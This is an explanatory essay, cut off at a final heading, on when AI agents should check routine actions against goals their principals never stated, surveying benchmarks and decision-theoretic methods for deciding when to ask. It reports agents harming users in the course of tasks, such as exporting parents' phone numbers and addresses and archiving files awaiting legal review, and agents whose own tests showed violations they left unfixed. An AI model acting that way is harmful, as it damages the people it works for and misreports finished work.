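# When AI agents should check routine actions against goals their users have not stated

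## Why a routine action can matter more than it seems

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on someone's behalf, such as by answering email, editing a calendar, or making and canceling bookings. The person it acts for is called the principal, a term from the law of agency, which requires an agent to interpret instructions as it reasonably believes the principal would want at the time it acts. Most of an AI agent's actions are routine, meaning that actions of that kind usually do no harm and nobody expects the agent to comment on them. Occasionally, a routine action damages something the principal cares about a great deal but never mentioned. It is hard to know when an agent should stop and check.

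Suppose a principal tells an agent, "move what you can off Thursday afternoon". The agent finds a half-hour call titled "sync with R." on the calendar, moves it to Monday, and goes on to the next entry. R. is a lender who must confirm the loan for the principal's house by Friday, but only an old email reveals this. The principal knows about the deadline but did not think of it while typing the instruction.

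The agent's action was routine, but how much an action matters depends on the particular case and the person's plans, not on the type of action. Nearly all of a thousand rescheduled calls make no difference to anyone, yet one of them can still matter. The same calendar change would have been harmless if the principal had already signed the loan, or if the agent had made it a month earlier. An agent that sorts its actions by type, treating payments as serious and calendar edits as minor, will miss the importance of this one. Meeting-scheduling agents have made this mistake in practice by cancelling a director's meeting.

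### Two readings, a missing detail, an unstated goal

The Thursday call is easy to confuse with two other situations in which an agent has incomplete information.

An instruction can be ambiguous or incomplete. If the principal writes "move my Thursday call" and there are two calls on Thursday, the agent has no basis for choosing between them. If the principal writes "move the sync with R. to the day we agreed", an agent with no record of that day can't carry out the instruction. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks, makes a similar distinction. An ambiguous request has several valid interpretations, each of which can lead to a complete answer, while a request missing critical information can't be solved until the agent obtains it.

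The Thursday instruction has one sensible reading, and the agent needs nothing more to carry it out, so it fits neither description. But carrying it out undermines an unstated goal, which is something the principal wants but did not mention in the instructions.

Harm to an unstated goal is the hardest of these problems to catch because nothing in the request or the tools signals it. When a request is ambiguous, both readings are in the text. When a detail is missing, the agent often discovers the gap as it works, for instance when the calendar tool requires a date. But when an agent is about to move the lender's Thursday call, the instruction is clear, the tool accepts the change, and the afternoon is cleared as requested. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about missing details in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. They argue that competing readings are present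 in a request, whereas missing information leaves no trace there, so a model can silently assume a value instead of asking. They offer this as reasoning, not as a measured result. It seems to apply even more strongly to the lender's call, because the agent doesn't have even an empty field to fill.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks. They wrote a fully specified version of each task and six variants in which the goal, the context or the constraints (the rules about which actions the agent may take) were either ambiguous or missing. Each model attempted every version under four harnesses, which are the software that supplies a model with context and manages its use of tools, for a total of 2,880 runs per condition. With full instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and respected the constraints in 98.7%. When the researchers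 left the constraints out, agents still completed the task in 77.5% of runs but respected the constraints in only 4.7%, and no run achieved both.

By contrast, leaving out the goal cut completion to 13.8%, partly because agents stopped to ask questions. The researchers estimated how much success would have risen if every agent that asked a question had then performed as it did with full instructions. The estimated gain was 24 points when the goal was missing but only about 3 when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about constraints.

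The 4.7% figure doesn't show how often ordinary errands go wrong, because the evaluators checked rules that nobody had given the agents, and the designers had put forbidden tools within easy reach. The rules were also operating restrictions, such as staying out of protected files, which are quite different from a person's plans for a house. But the same pattern applies to the Thursday call. An agent tends to stop when it hasn't been given a goal, but it can finish the task smoothly when nobody has told it about a prohibition.

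Ambiguity is still difficult in practice, even though two visible readings give an agent something to notice. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) compared language models' judgments about a question with their responses when they received it as an ordinary query. The models could recognise ambiguity when asked to look for it, but they rarely asked for clarification, and they were even less likely to ask when they had retrieved documents to work from.

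### The evidence may be within reach

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together are insufficient to determine what the agent should do. By that definition, the Thursday instruction may not be underspecified for an agent with access to the inbox, because the old email shows what the agent should do, even though the agent has no particular reason to read it.

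Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, built a benchmark of such cases from software engineering and research. In their main example, checkout keeps timing out and a user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the response lost, so an agent that follows the instruction literally charges customers twice. The researchers also analysed 100 coding sessions and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later turned out to be necessary. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions (52%) from the project itself.

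Agents often fail to make that inference. The success rates of eight leading models each fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the models received a partial instruction instead of the full one. In 21 of 100 failed attempts that the researchers audited, the agent's own test showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it.

The user who wants the payment module does not know about the double charge, so asking about it might not help, and the agent has to work it out from the logs. With the Thursday call, the agent could ask instead, because the principal with the house loan could answer in a few seconds.

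Agents show the same weakness on everyday errands. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 simulated phone tasks around requests such as "Delete old documents to free up space", where any reasonable person would expect the agent to spare active projects and files without a backup. The best of 16 models, all now superseded, met every hidden requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. This figure does not show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model had failed it, and the agents could not ask the user questions. In runs that met only some requirements, one recurring fault was that the agent acted on what it could see at the start and did not check for anything else, such as calendar conflicts.

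### What the agent can do about the call

An agent that has reached the entry "sync with R." has five options. It can move the call without comment or leave it where it is. The other three options surface the action, which means bringing it to the principal's attention. The agent can send a notice that it has moved the call or is going to, which needs no reply. It can ask a clarifying question about what the principal wants, or make a confirmation request, which asks permission for one particular action.

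| The agent... | If R. is the lender | If R. is a colleague with nothing urgent |
|---|---|---|
| moves the call without comment | The principal may lose the loan, and finds out too late | The time is free, and the principal never had to think about it |
| moves the call and gives notice | The principal can reverse the move, if the notice reaches them in time | The principal has one more line to read |
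| asks, "Does anything on Thursday have a deadline behind it?" | The loan comes up, and possibly something else does too | The principal stops, thinks, and answers no |
| requests confirmation: "May I move the call with R. to Monday?" | The principal refuses | The principal approves something obvious |
| leaves the call alone | The loan is safe | The afternoon still has a call in it |

Some of these options are less reliable than they appear in the table. A notice protects the loan only if the principal reads it before Friday and R. still has the time free. A confirmation request works only if the principal connects "R." with the house while glancing at a phone. Leaving the call alone seems safe, and the words "what you can" allow it, but an agent that left every doubtful entry in place would fail to clear the afternoon as asked.

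An agent that moves the call without comment may have judged the move harmless, or may never have considered whether it could do harm. The calendar looks the same either way. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that do research for a user, sorts responses to incomplete queries into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of having recognised a gap. Whether the agent considered the move matters for the remedy, because better estimates would help only an agent that considered it and misjudged it.

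### Two errors and a way to weigh them

The agent can go wrong by staying silent when an action matters or by interrupting when it doesn't. Either error is easy to eliminate on its own. An agent that asks for confirmation of every change would almost certainly have saved the loan, but approving a dozen moves one by one is nearly as much work for the principal as clearing the afternoon themselves. Unless the agent gets better at telling the lender's call from the other appointments, it can reduce one error only by making more of the other.

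The principal also sees every needless question immediately and can complain about it, but if the agent says nothing about the loan, the principal won't complain until Friday, or at all if the lender turns out to be flexible. An agent that learns only from its principal's complaints would therefore probably drift towards saying too little.

An agent can compare the two errors using three ideas from decision theory. A belief is how probable the agent thinks something is. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the principal. The expected value of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

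Suppose the agent measures utility in minutes of the principal's time. Moving a harmless call is worth 30, the length of the call. Losing the loan is as bad as wasting 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, which is probably too low for a house. Leaving the call alone counts as zero. Suppose also that the agent believes there is a 1% chance that moving this call will lose the principal something of that size. The expected value of moving it is then

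0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 6,000 = 29.7 − 60 = −30.3 minutes.

So the agent should leave the call alone, even though moving it would be fine 99 times in 100. The two choices break even when the chance of harm is 30 in 6,030, or about one in 200. Below that, the agent should move the call. This compares only two of the five options. Asking the principal may well be better than either, but working that out takes a longer calculation.

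The method is older than language models. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read the email a user had just opened and offered to set up an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, with a classifier trained on about a thousand messages. Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes (the program acts or holds back, and the user did or did not want the service) and found the probability at which acting and holding back are equally good. This threshold depends on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more damage when the user is deep in another task, so the program needs to be surer before it acts. Unlike the probability in the example above, Horvitz's is the chance that the user wants the action, so a high number favours acting. LookOut also had only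 three options (act, open a dialogue or do nothing), while the Thursday agent has five.

LookOut's task was easier in one respect, because it only had to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule something, a goal its designers had picked in advance. For the Thursday call, the agent has to estimate the probability that some goal nobody has named depends on this particular half hour. Based on the calendar entry alone, even 1% may be too high. Once the agent has read the old email, 90% might be closer.

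## Inferring goals the principal has not stated

The old email would settle most of the doubt about the Thursday call, but the agent needs a reason to open it. Reading the whole inbox before every calendar change would be slow and intrusive, and would usually turn up nothing. It is better for the agent to start with the action and look further only when something about the action gives it a reason to.

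### From a calendar entry to a suspicion

An agent can get from "sync with R." to the loan in four steps.

1. List what the action changes. Moving the call frees half an hour on Thursday. It also takes up a slot on Monday, sends R. a notice, and delays whatever the call was for by four days.
2. Find who and what depends on it. Suppose the invitation shows R.'s full address, which is at a bank. Then somebody outside the principal's workplace expects this call, and some piece of the bank's business may be waiting for it.
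3. Search the records for deadlines and commitments. The agent searches the inbox for R.'s address and for any date between Thursday and Monday, because those are the days the move would skip. It finds the message about confirming the loan by Friday.
4. Compare the result with what most people would want. Hardly anyone would give up a house loan for a free half hour, so the agent should assume that this principal wouldn't either.

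The fourth step often helps with the third. The agent can use general knowledge about calls with banks, which tend to involve signatures, rates and closing dates, to decide what to search for. A language model can propose such possibilities for a decision method to weigh, but the agent won't search for a possibility that is never proposed.

Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the agent's odds that the call matters by how many times more likely that evidence is if the call matters than if it doesn't. Suppose one call in 500 like this one has something serious behind it. Suppose a bank's address is 50 times more likely on a serious call than on a harmless one and, among calls with banks, an email about a Friday deadline is 100 times more likely if the call is serious.

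| What the agent knows | Odds that the call matters | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar entry | 1 to 499 | 0.2% |
| R.'s address is at a bank | 50 to 499 | 9% |
| An email mentions a Friday deadline | 5,000 to 499 | 91% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much an agent can learn from a quick check. Moving the call stops being worthwhile once the chance of harm passes about one in 200. The agent's estimate is below that threshold when it has seen only the calendar entry, and far above it once it has seen the address, before it has opened any messages. For most entries, the agent would find a colleague's address and a weekly meeting, and it could reasonably stop checking there.

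### Evidence in how things already stand

Some evidence of what a person cares about isn't written down. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. A visitor knows not to knock it down because someone clearly put a lot of effort into building it, which they wouldn't have done unless they cared about it.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. A robot whose only goal is to reach the door would break the vase. But Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she probably would have broken it by now.

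Suppose an indifferent owner has a 20% chance of breaking the vase each day, and a careful owner never breaks it. With an indifferent owner, the vase has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of surviving ten days. Finding it intact after that time therefore raises the odds that Alice cares about it roughly ninefold. The carpet in the same room is much less informative, because it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it.

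The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this kind of inference for many features of the room at once. It describes Alice's goals by a set of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature, such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that she nearly always takes the better action when a lot depends on the choice, and acts almost at random when little does. This assumption gives a probability for every path τ that she might have taken. Adding up the paths that end in the room as the robot finds it, s₀, gives

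p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all paths τ that end in s₀.

The algorithm looks for the weights that make this probability highest. The robot then multiplies the weights for its instruction by a number that sets how much the instruction counts, and adds the two sets of weights together.

Shah and colleagues compared the method with simpler safeguards in small grid worlds. One safeguard penalised any departure from the starting state. In a room with a moving toy train, it made the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. Another safeguard penalised changes that put some states out of reach. It spared the train, but in a later test it let the train run out of power, because it treated using up a battery as a side effect, a change that was not part of the task. With the new method, the robot delivered the battery. One battery had already gone and the train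 was still running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run.

The ability to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones is important for an agent with a calendar, whose job is to change things.

The method failed when the vase stood in a part of the room that Alice had no reason to cross. She would not have broken it whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did, and the robot broke it. The Thursday call may have the same problem. If the principal had cleared three afternoons this month and kept a call with R. each time, that would be good evidence that the calls matter. But if this call went into the calendar last week and the principal has had no reason to move it since, its presence is very little evidence of that.

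The algorithm also needs a model of how the world works. The researchers supplied the rules of each grid world and a hand-written list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) later extended the approach to simulated robots. An office calendar raises a further difficulty, because many entries stay there only because nobody removes them. A weekly meeting that nobody attends can remain for years, and an agent that didn't know calendars repeat meetings automatically might conclude that somebody was deliberately keeping it.

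Goals inferred in this way tend to clash with the instruction, because the robot's inferences from the room mostly favour leaving it alone, while almost any instruction requires some change. Shah and colleagues added the two sets of weights, but they suggested that the robot might instead ask Alice about the conflict. For the Thursday agent, this would mean that an inferred goal is a reason to mention the move to the principal, but doesn't entitle the agent to overrule them.

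### Agents that don't look

Many agents act before gathering any evidence. The phone tasks by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter show this clearly, because the agents could have found the evidence. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one other completed with every requirement met, so each scenario was solvable.

The researchers then examined 156 runs that met some requirements and missed others. In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture, and most agents turned on captions on the phone. A single query would have shown that the sound was going to an Apple TV in the lecture room, which has its own caption settings, but agents skipped that query in 73% of scenarios of this type. When the task was to archive old documents, 68% of agents never checked the files' review status, so they archived documents awaiting legal review along with the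 rest.

Successful runs typically began by checking the calendar, the sound settings or the file details. A larger reasoning budget did not replace this step. With it, two of six models gained about 1.5 percentage points and the other four lost between 0.5 and 3.4. This would be expected if agents fail mainly because they don't look up the relevant information, since longer reasoning does not supply a fact the agent never retrieved.

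Bai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MapSatisfyBench*, found a similar pattern using 500 cases from the anonymised logs of a map service. They inferred what each person had needed from their later behaviour, then kept only the needs that an agent could have inferred before it answered. For example, someone who has just arrived by train without a car might look up a nearby hospital and ask, "How can I get there?" Driving directions would answer the question but wouldn't help them get to the hospital.

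The best of 12 models met 92.7% of the stated requirements. The best score on unstated needs was 71.7%, with needs weighted by the strength of the evidence for them. All the models rarely opened the user's profile, and they tended to ask the user for information that was already available. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because a request for a route points directly to the route-planning tool but not to the profile, so the agent must first notice that the request isn't enough. Similarly, an instruction to clear an afternoon points to the calendar but not to the inbox.

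In this test, GPT-5.3 graded the answers and played the simulated user, a language model that stands in for the principal and holds information back until the agent asks. GPT-5.3 was also one of the 12 models tested, so small differences between models mean little. But the unstated needs came from what real people later did, which makes them more convincing than needs a researcher imagined.

### Agents that look in the wrong place

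An agent that does search may still miss the record that matters. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) presents a test that closely resembles the Thursday call. Each request is ordinary, but facts scattered through the user's records can make it a bad idea. In one example, a user wants to register for an exam at 19:00. No single record rules this out, but together they show that a workshop ends at 18:10, that the user must collect identity documents from a hotel by 18:30, and that the exam centre is 45 minutes away.

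Each invented user has about 2,000 short records, and the right decision depends on about four of them. The researchers tested three small models and counted an answer as correct only if it reached the right decision for the right reason. These are the results for requests that did conflict with the records:

| Model | Given only the deciding facts | Given all the records | Keyword search | Search aimed at conflicts |
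|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.5% | 30.8% | 41.8% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 76.5% | 55.7% | 40.3% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.6% | 71.9% | 57.2% | 75.9% |

The models usually recognised a conflict when they were given only the deciding facts, so the larger difficulty was finding those facts among irrelevant ones. A keyword search on the request works badly because a record about collecting documents from a hotel doesn't mention the exam. The first ten results included at least one deciding record for 63% of requests, but included all the deciding records for only 5%.

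In the aimed search, the agent first names up to three things that could make the request a bad idea, such as an earlier commitment. It then searches for them, follows links from the records it finds to similar ones, and discards records irrelevant to the decision. When the researchers removed the step that follows links, GPT-5.4-mini's score on conflicts fell from 59.2% to 52.4%. When they removed the opening plan instead, it fell to 54.2%. The Thursday agent does something similar when it searches for dates between Thursday and Monday, because that query describes the possible harm rather than the task.

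The aimed search made GPT-5.4-mini only slightly more prone to false alarms. It reached the wrong decision on 3.2% of requests with no conflict, compared with 2.7% with the keyword search. The other two models made fewer such errors with the aimed search. The choice of model mattered more. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught the most conflicts, but when it had all the records it also reached the wrong decision on 18% of requests with no conflict, compared with about 5% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for GPT-5.4-mini. Larger models might catch more conflicts and raise fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4-mini also generated the records and graded the answers, although human reviewers agreed with about 93% of its grades.

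An agent should be only partly reassured when a search finds nothing. Suppose the agent knows that R. works at a bank, which puts the chance of harm at 9%, and a keyword search finds no deadline. If such searches find 63% of real deadlines and never produce false ones, the empty result lowers the chance of harm only to about 3.6%, which is still seven times the break-even point.

### Agents that find the evidence and don't use it

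An agent may read the lender's email on Monday and still fail to connect it with "R." when it reaches the calendar entry on Wednesday. Du, Li and Zhang (2026), in *EComAgentBench*, found signs of this kind of failure in 662 shopping tasks based on real Amazon products. They split each shopper's requirements among the request, a profile the agent could open, and scripted answers it could get by asking.

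GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the request, 69.8% of those in the profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. It finished 99.4% of the tasks, so running out of steps can't explain the gap. Almost all seven models opened the profile, and Du and colleagues conclude that the agents had the information but didn't act on it. Each requirement appeared in only one place, so part of the gap could also reflect which requirements went into the profile.

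The models also did worse as the number of unstated requirements grew. A choice counted as accurate if it was the exact target product or met every requirement. Average accuracy across the seven models fell from 51.8% when the request had at most one implied requirement to 27.2% when it had three or more. Adding stated requirements had no such effect. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose accurately in 57.1% of tasks.

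The results from Kim and colleagues support the same conclusion. Even when GPT-5.4-mini was given only the deciding facts, it erred on nearly a quarter of the conflicts. Better search alone would not prevent such failures. Just before acting, the agent would also need to check its planned action against what it had found.

### How much agents leave to the user

*π-BENCH* (2026) tests agents over long working relationships with five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each bring the agent 20 tasks in sequence. Some of the tasks' 524 unstated requirements, such as using a file format the user settled on weeks before, depend on earlier sessions. The benchmark records whether the agent meets each requirement unprompted, asks a question aimed at it, or leaves the user to bring it up.

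| Model | Agent met it unprompted | Agent asked about it | User had to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 63.2% | 10.5% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.6% | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8% | 12.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% | 8.4% | 47.4% |

The five other models fell within the same ranges. The benchmark uses the label "inferred" for requirements that the agent asked about, so a high "inferred" score does not mean that the agent worked them out for itself.

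An agent can meet an unstated requirement without inferring it, because ordinary good practice would satisfy some of them. To see how much the history helped, the researchers removed the earlier sessions from groups of linked tasks and ran only the last task in each group. The share of requirements that GPT-5.4 either met unprompted or asked about fell from 78.5% to 64.9%, and the average fall across three models was 9.5 points. The agents were therefore using the record of past sessions, but most of their score did not depend on it.

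The quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points, because the simulated user eventually supplies whatever the agent has missed. But clearing an afternoon would not prompt the principal with the house loan to mention the lender before Friday.

### Newer models find more

Recent models are much better at finding obligations in a person's records. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in a simulated company. Each model went through one employee's email, chat, calendar and files, listed what the employee still had to do, and then tried to do it. Across 120 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 50.3% of the obligations, Claude Opus 5.5 found 94.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9%. The strongest models overall lost most of their marks while carrying out the work.

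Finding most obligations is useful only if the agent can also tell which ones are still open. Grok 4.7 found 94.1% of the tasks, but it treated 88% of the finished items on its lists as still open, compared with 19% for Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that makes this mistake might find the lender's email, overlook a later message confirming the loan, and warn about a deadline that no longer mattered.

These results come from an easier problem. Colleagues had written their requests explicitly, and the agent had instructions to look for obligations and open every message a person had sent in the period. An agent told to clear an afternoon has no such instructions. If the newest models move the lender's call, it is more likely that they never started a search than that they failed to complete one, since they seem well able to do so.

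### The privacy cost of searching

All this searching takes place in private records. The inbox that contains the lender's email may also contain medical results and letters from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. *π-BENCH* warns that an agent that infers too much may expose private information or go beyond what the user intended.

An agent can create risk by passing on what it has read, as well as by reading it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe agents that had to export a youth sports roster for a tournament organiser and included every field in the file, among them home addresses and parents' phone numbers. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests both whether an assistant speaks up when it should and whether it holds back when it should. It should speak up if the user asks about a train to Newark while the calendar shows a flight from JFK, but in other cases it should leave a sensitive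 subject alone.

The four steps can keep the search narrow. When R.'s address is at a bank, a 9% chance of losing 6,000 minutes' worth of value is an expected loss of about 550 minutes, and most principals would probably accept the agent reading a few emails from the bank to avoid it. For a call with a 0.2% chance of harm, the expected loss is 12 minutes, which is a weak reason to search someone's email.

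Giving a model fewer records need not make it less accurate. All three models that Kim and colleagues tested did better on conflicts with a few well-chosen records than with the entire collection. The software still had to index every record, so a narrow search improves privacy by limiting what the model reads and might repeat, without reducing what the system stores.

Some goals leave no record that an agent could search. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, distinguishes between information that an agent can recover from a user's history and information that only the user can give. If the principal had arranged the loan by telephone, the agent could read the whole inbox and learn nothing about it. So when a narrow search finds nothing but the suspicion remains, asking the principal will often be better than searching more widely.

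Privacy also affects how the agent words that question. "May I move the call with R.?" discloses nothing to a colleague who glances at the principal's phone, but it may not remind the principal of the house. Naming the mortgage would remind them but could also reveal it to the colleague. "R. needs an answer by Friday. Keep Thursday's call?" is a reasonable compromise, since the deadline is probably what will remind the principal.

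## Calculating whether a question is worth its cost

Even a well-worded question takes some of the principal's time, and most answers would only tell the agent to carry on. Decision theory can help the agent estimate in advance whether an answer is likely to be worth the interruption. The value of information is how much better the agent can expect its decision to be if it gets an answer before acting. The agent should ask when this value outweighs the time, effort and concentration that the principal would lose to the question.

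The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). His example was a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Howard calculated the most the company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before naming its own price. The information is valuable only because the company can act on it, by bidding just below the rival or by staying out if the rival's price wouldn't cover the company's costs.

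### How to value a question

Let b be the agent's belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the different goals θ that the principal might have. Let U(θ, a) be the utility of action a if the goal is θ. If the agent acts immediately, the best it can expect is

V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

Now suppose the agent asks a question q first. Each possible answer y would change its belief from b to b_y, and the agent would then choose the best action for that new belief. It doesn't yet know which answer it will get, so it averages over them:

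VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

If c is the interruption cost, the agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c.

The value of information, before subtracting the cost of asking, can't be negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. It is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the principal replied, so a question is worth asking only if at least one plausible answer would change the agent's action.

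*Information Value Theory* describes how people should decide, but people may also roughly follow it when they ask questions. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they would choose if they knew everything relevant. The expected loss, called expected regret, equals the value of a question that would remove all doubt.

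### The Thursday call in minutes

Suppose that moving a harmless call gains the principal 20 minutes, a little less than its full length, because someone has to fit it in on Monday. Moving the lender's call loses 2,000 minutes, roughly the work of arranging another loan. Leaving the call alone gains nothing, and asking costs 3 minutes. If p is the chance that the call is crucial, the agent's options are worth:

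- moving the call: 20(1 − p) − 2,000p
- leaving it: 0
- asking, then moving it only if it is harmless: 20(1 − p) − 3

Moving the call and asking first both gain 20 minutes if the move is harmless, which has probability 1 − p. Asking takes 3 minutes but avoids the expected loss of 2,000p minutes from a harmful move. Asking is therefore better than moving the call without asking when 2,000p is greater than 3, or p is above 0.15%. It is better than leaving the call alone when 20(1 − p) is greater than 3, or p is below 85%.

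The evidence about R. gives three values of p to try:

| What the agent knows | p | Move | Leave | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar entry | 0.2% | 16.0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| R.'s address is at a bank | 9% | −161.8 | 0 | 15.2 |
| An email mentions a Friday deadline | 91% | −1,818.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

An agent that has read the email should leave the call where it is without asking, though it may still be worth telling the principal why the afternoon isn't clear. The agent should ask in the other two cases.

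Moving the call without asking is right only if p is below 0.15%, or about one in 667. At that probability, asking about each of 667 such calls would take 2,001 minutes in total and prevent one loss of 2,000. The limit falls as the possible loss grows relative to the time asking takes. It would be 15% if the worst outcome were a loss of 20 minutes, and 0.015% if it were a loss of 20,000.

The answer is never worth more than about 20 minutes, even though moving the call could lose the principal 2,000, because the agent can always avoid that loss by leaving the call alone. At most, the answer lets the agent gain the benefit of moving it. The answer is worth much more when leaving the call would also lose the principal time. If the principal needed the whole afternoon free and leaving the call in place would lose them 500 minutes, the answer could be worth up to 386 minutes.

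### Checking before asking

An agent can often lower p without asking the user. If it looked only at the calendar, it would ask about every entry, because one call in 500 has something serious behind it, and that rate is already above the limit for staying silent.

Suppose half of all serious calls come from a bank's address, compared with one in 100 harmless ones. For the roughly 99% of entries without a bank's address, p falls to 0.1%, which is low enough for the agent to move the call without asking. For the rest, p rises to 9% and the agent should ask. The average result improves from 17.0 to 17.9 minutes per entry, and the principal gets about one question for every 90 entries.

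The agent will still make mistakes, because about one in a thousand of the calls it moves without asking will be serious and come from somewhere other than a bank. Each of these mistakes loses the principal 2,000 minutes, so the expected loss is 2 minutes per call, which is less than the 3 minutes it would take to ask. Under this rule, the agent accepts a small risk of a serious mistake when preventing it would take more of the principal's time than it would save on average.

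### Horvitz's two thresholds

Horvitz used expected utilities to work out when LookOut, his scheduling assistant, should act, ask or do nothing. Let g be the probability that the user wants to schedule something, given the email they have just opened. Let u(act, wanted) be the utility of acting when the user wants the service, and so on for the other outcomes. Then

value of acting = g × u(act, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(act, unwanted)

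value of doing nothing = g × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(nothing, unwanted).

Setting the two equal gives the threshold for acting. Horvitz then added dialogue as a third option, with its own two utilities, u(ask, wanted) and u(ask, unwanted). If the user wants the service, asking first is usually a little worse than simply providing it. If the user doesn't want it, asking is usually less annoying than going ahead. Asking therefore tends to be best when the probability that the user wants the service is in the middle of the range.

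Here is an example with invented utilities between 0 and 1:

| | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Program asks | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Program does nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, the program should do nothing when the probability is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 86%, and act when it is above 86%. If the program couldn't ask, it should act above 53% and do nothing below that. A more annoying question would narrow the range in which asking is best, and if the question were annoying enough, asking would never be best.

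The same model applies to the Thursday call if g is the probability that the principal would agree to move it. The agent should then leave the call alone when g is below 15%, ask when g is between 15% and 99.85%, and move the call without asking only when g is higher, so it should ask even if it is 99% sure the principal would agree.

In Horvitz's model, a designer or user assigns the utility of a dialogue directly. The value-of-information formula instead calculates it from what the agent would do after each answer. The difference matters little for a program with one standard question, but an agent that could ask many different questions needs a way to compare them.

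LookOut's users could set either the utilities or the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that choosing a threshold implicitly assumes some set of utilities, so one way to check a threshold is to work out the utilities it implies. If an agent asks only when the chance of harm is above 5%, and a question takes 3 minutes, its settings imply that the worst possible mistake wastes an hour.

LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and left the rest to the user. An agent clearing Thursday afternoon could similarly move the entries it is sure about and leave R.'s call until last.

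### Having a language model estimate the value

LookOut had one goal to estimate, whereas a language model can consider many goals and many questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the formula into a procedure that a model can follow without further training:

1. The model gives a probability to each goal in its hypothesis set, which is the set of possible goals that it takes into account.
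2. It writes several candidate questions, each with a short list of possible answers, such as yes and no.
3. For each question, it predicts how a person with each goal would answer. Combined with the probabilities of the goals, this gives the probability of each answer.
4. It imagines receiving each answer, estimates the probabilities again, and finds the best action in each case.
5. It subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking. If the best question still has a positive value, the model asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise, it acts.

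The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. In one test, the model had to identify either an animal from a list of 100, for 1 point, or a patient's illness from a list of 15, for 10 points. Each question carried the same penalty in both games.

They compared the method with an agent that stops asking once it is 90% confident. In their example of the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident that the animal was an alpaca, because another question was no longer worth asking. The confidence-based agent reached question 17 before giving the same answer. In the diagnosis example, the confidence-based agent stopped after nine questions and was wrong, while the value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and was right. A confidence threshold ignores how serious a mistake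 would be, so it led to too many questions in the animal game and too few in the diagnosis.

The method also needed fewer questions to predict which of three flights a traveller would prefer. With it, GPT-4.1 scored 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions, while an agent that asked a fixed number of questions needed four to reach the same score.

By the researchers' count, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worst when questions were expensive, as in these results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined guessing games:

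| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The alternatives had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best setting for each cost after seeing the results. Still, the negative score in the last row suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it can expect to gain more than the question costs, so on average it shouldn't do worse than an agent that never asks. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for illnesses.

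### Asking, or acting and being corrected

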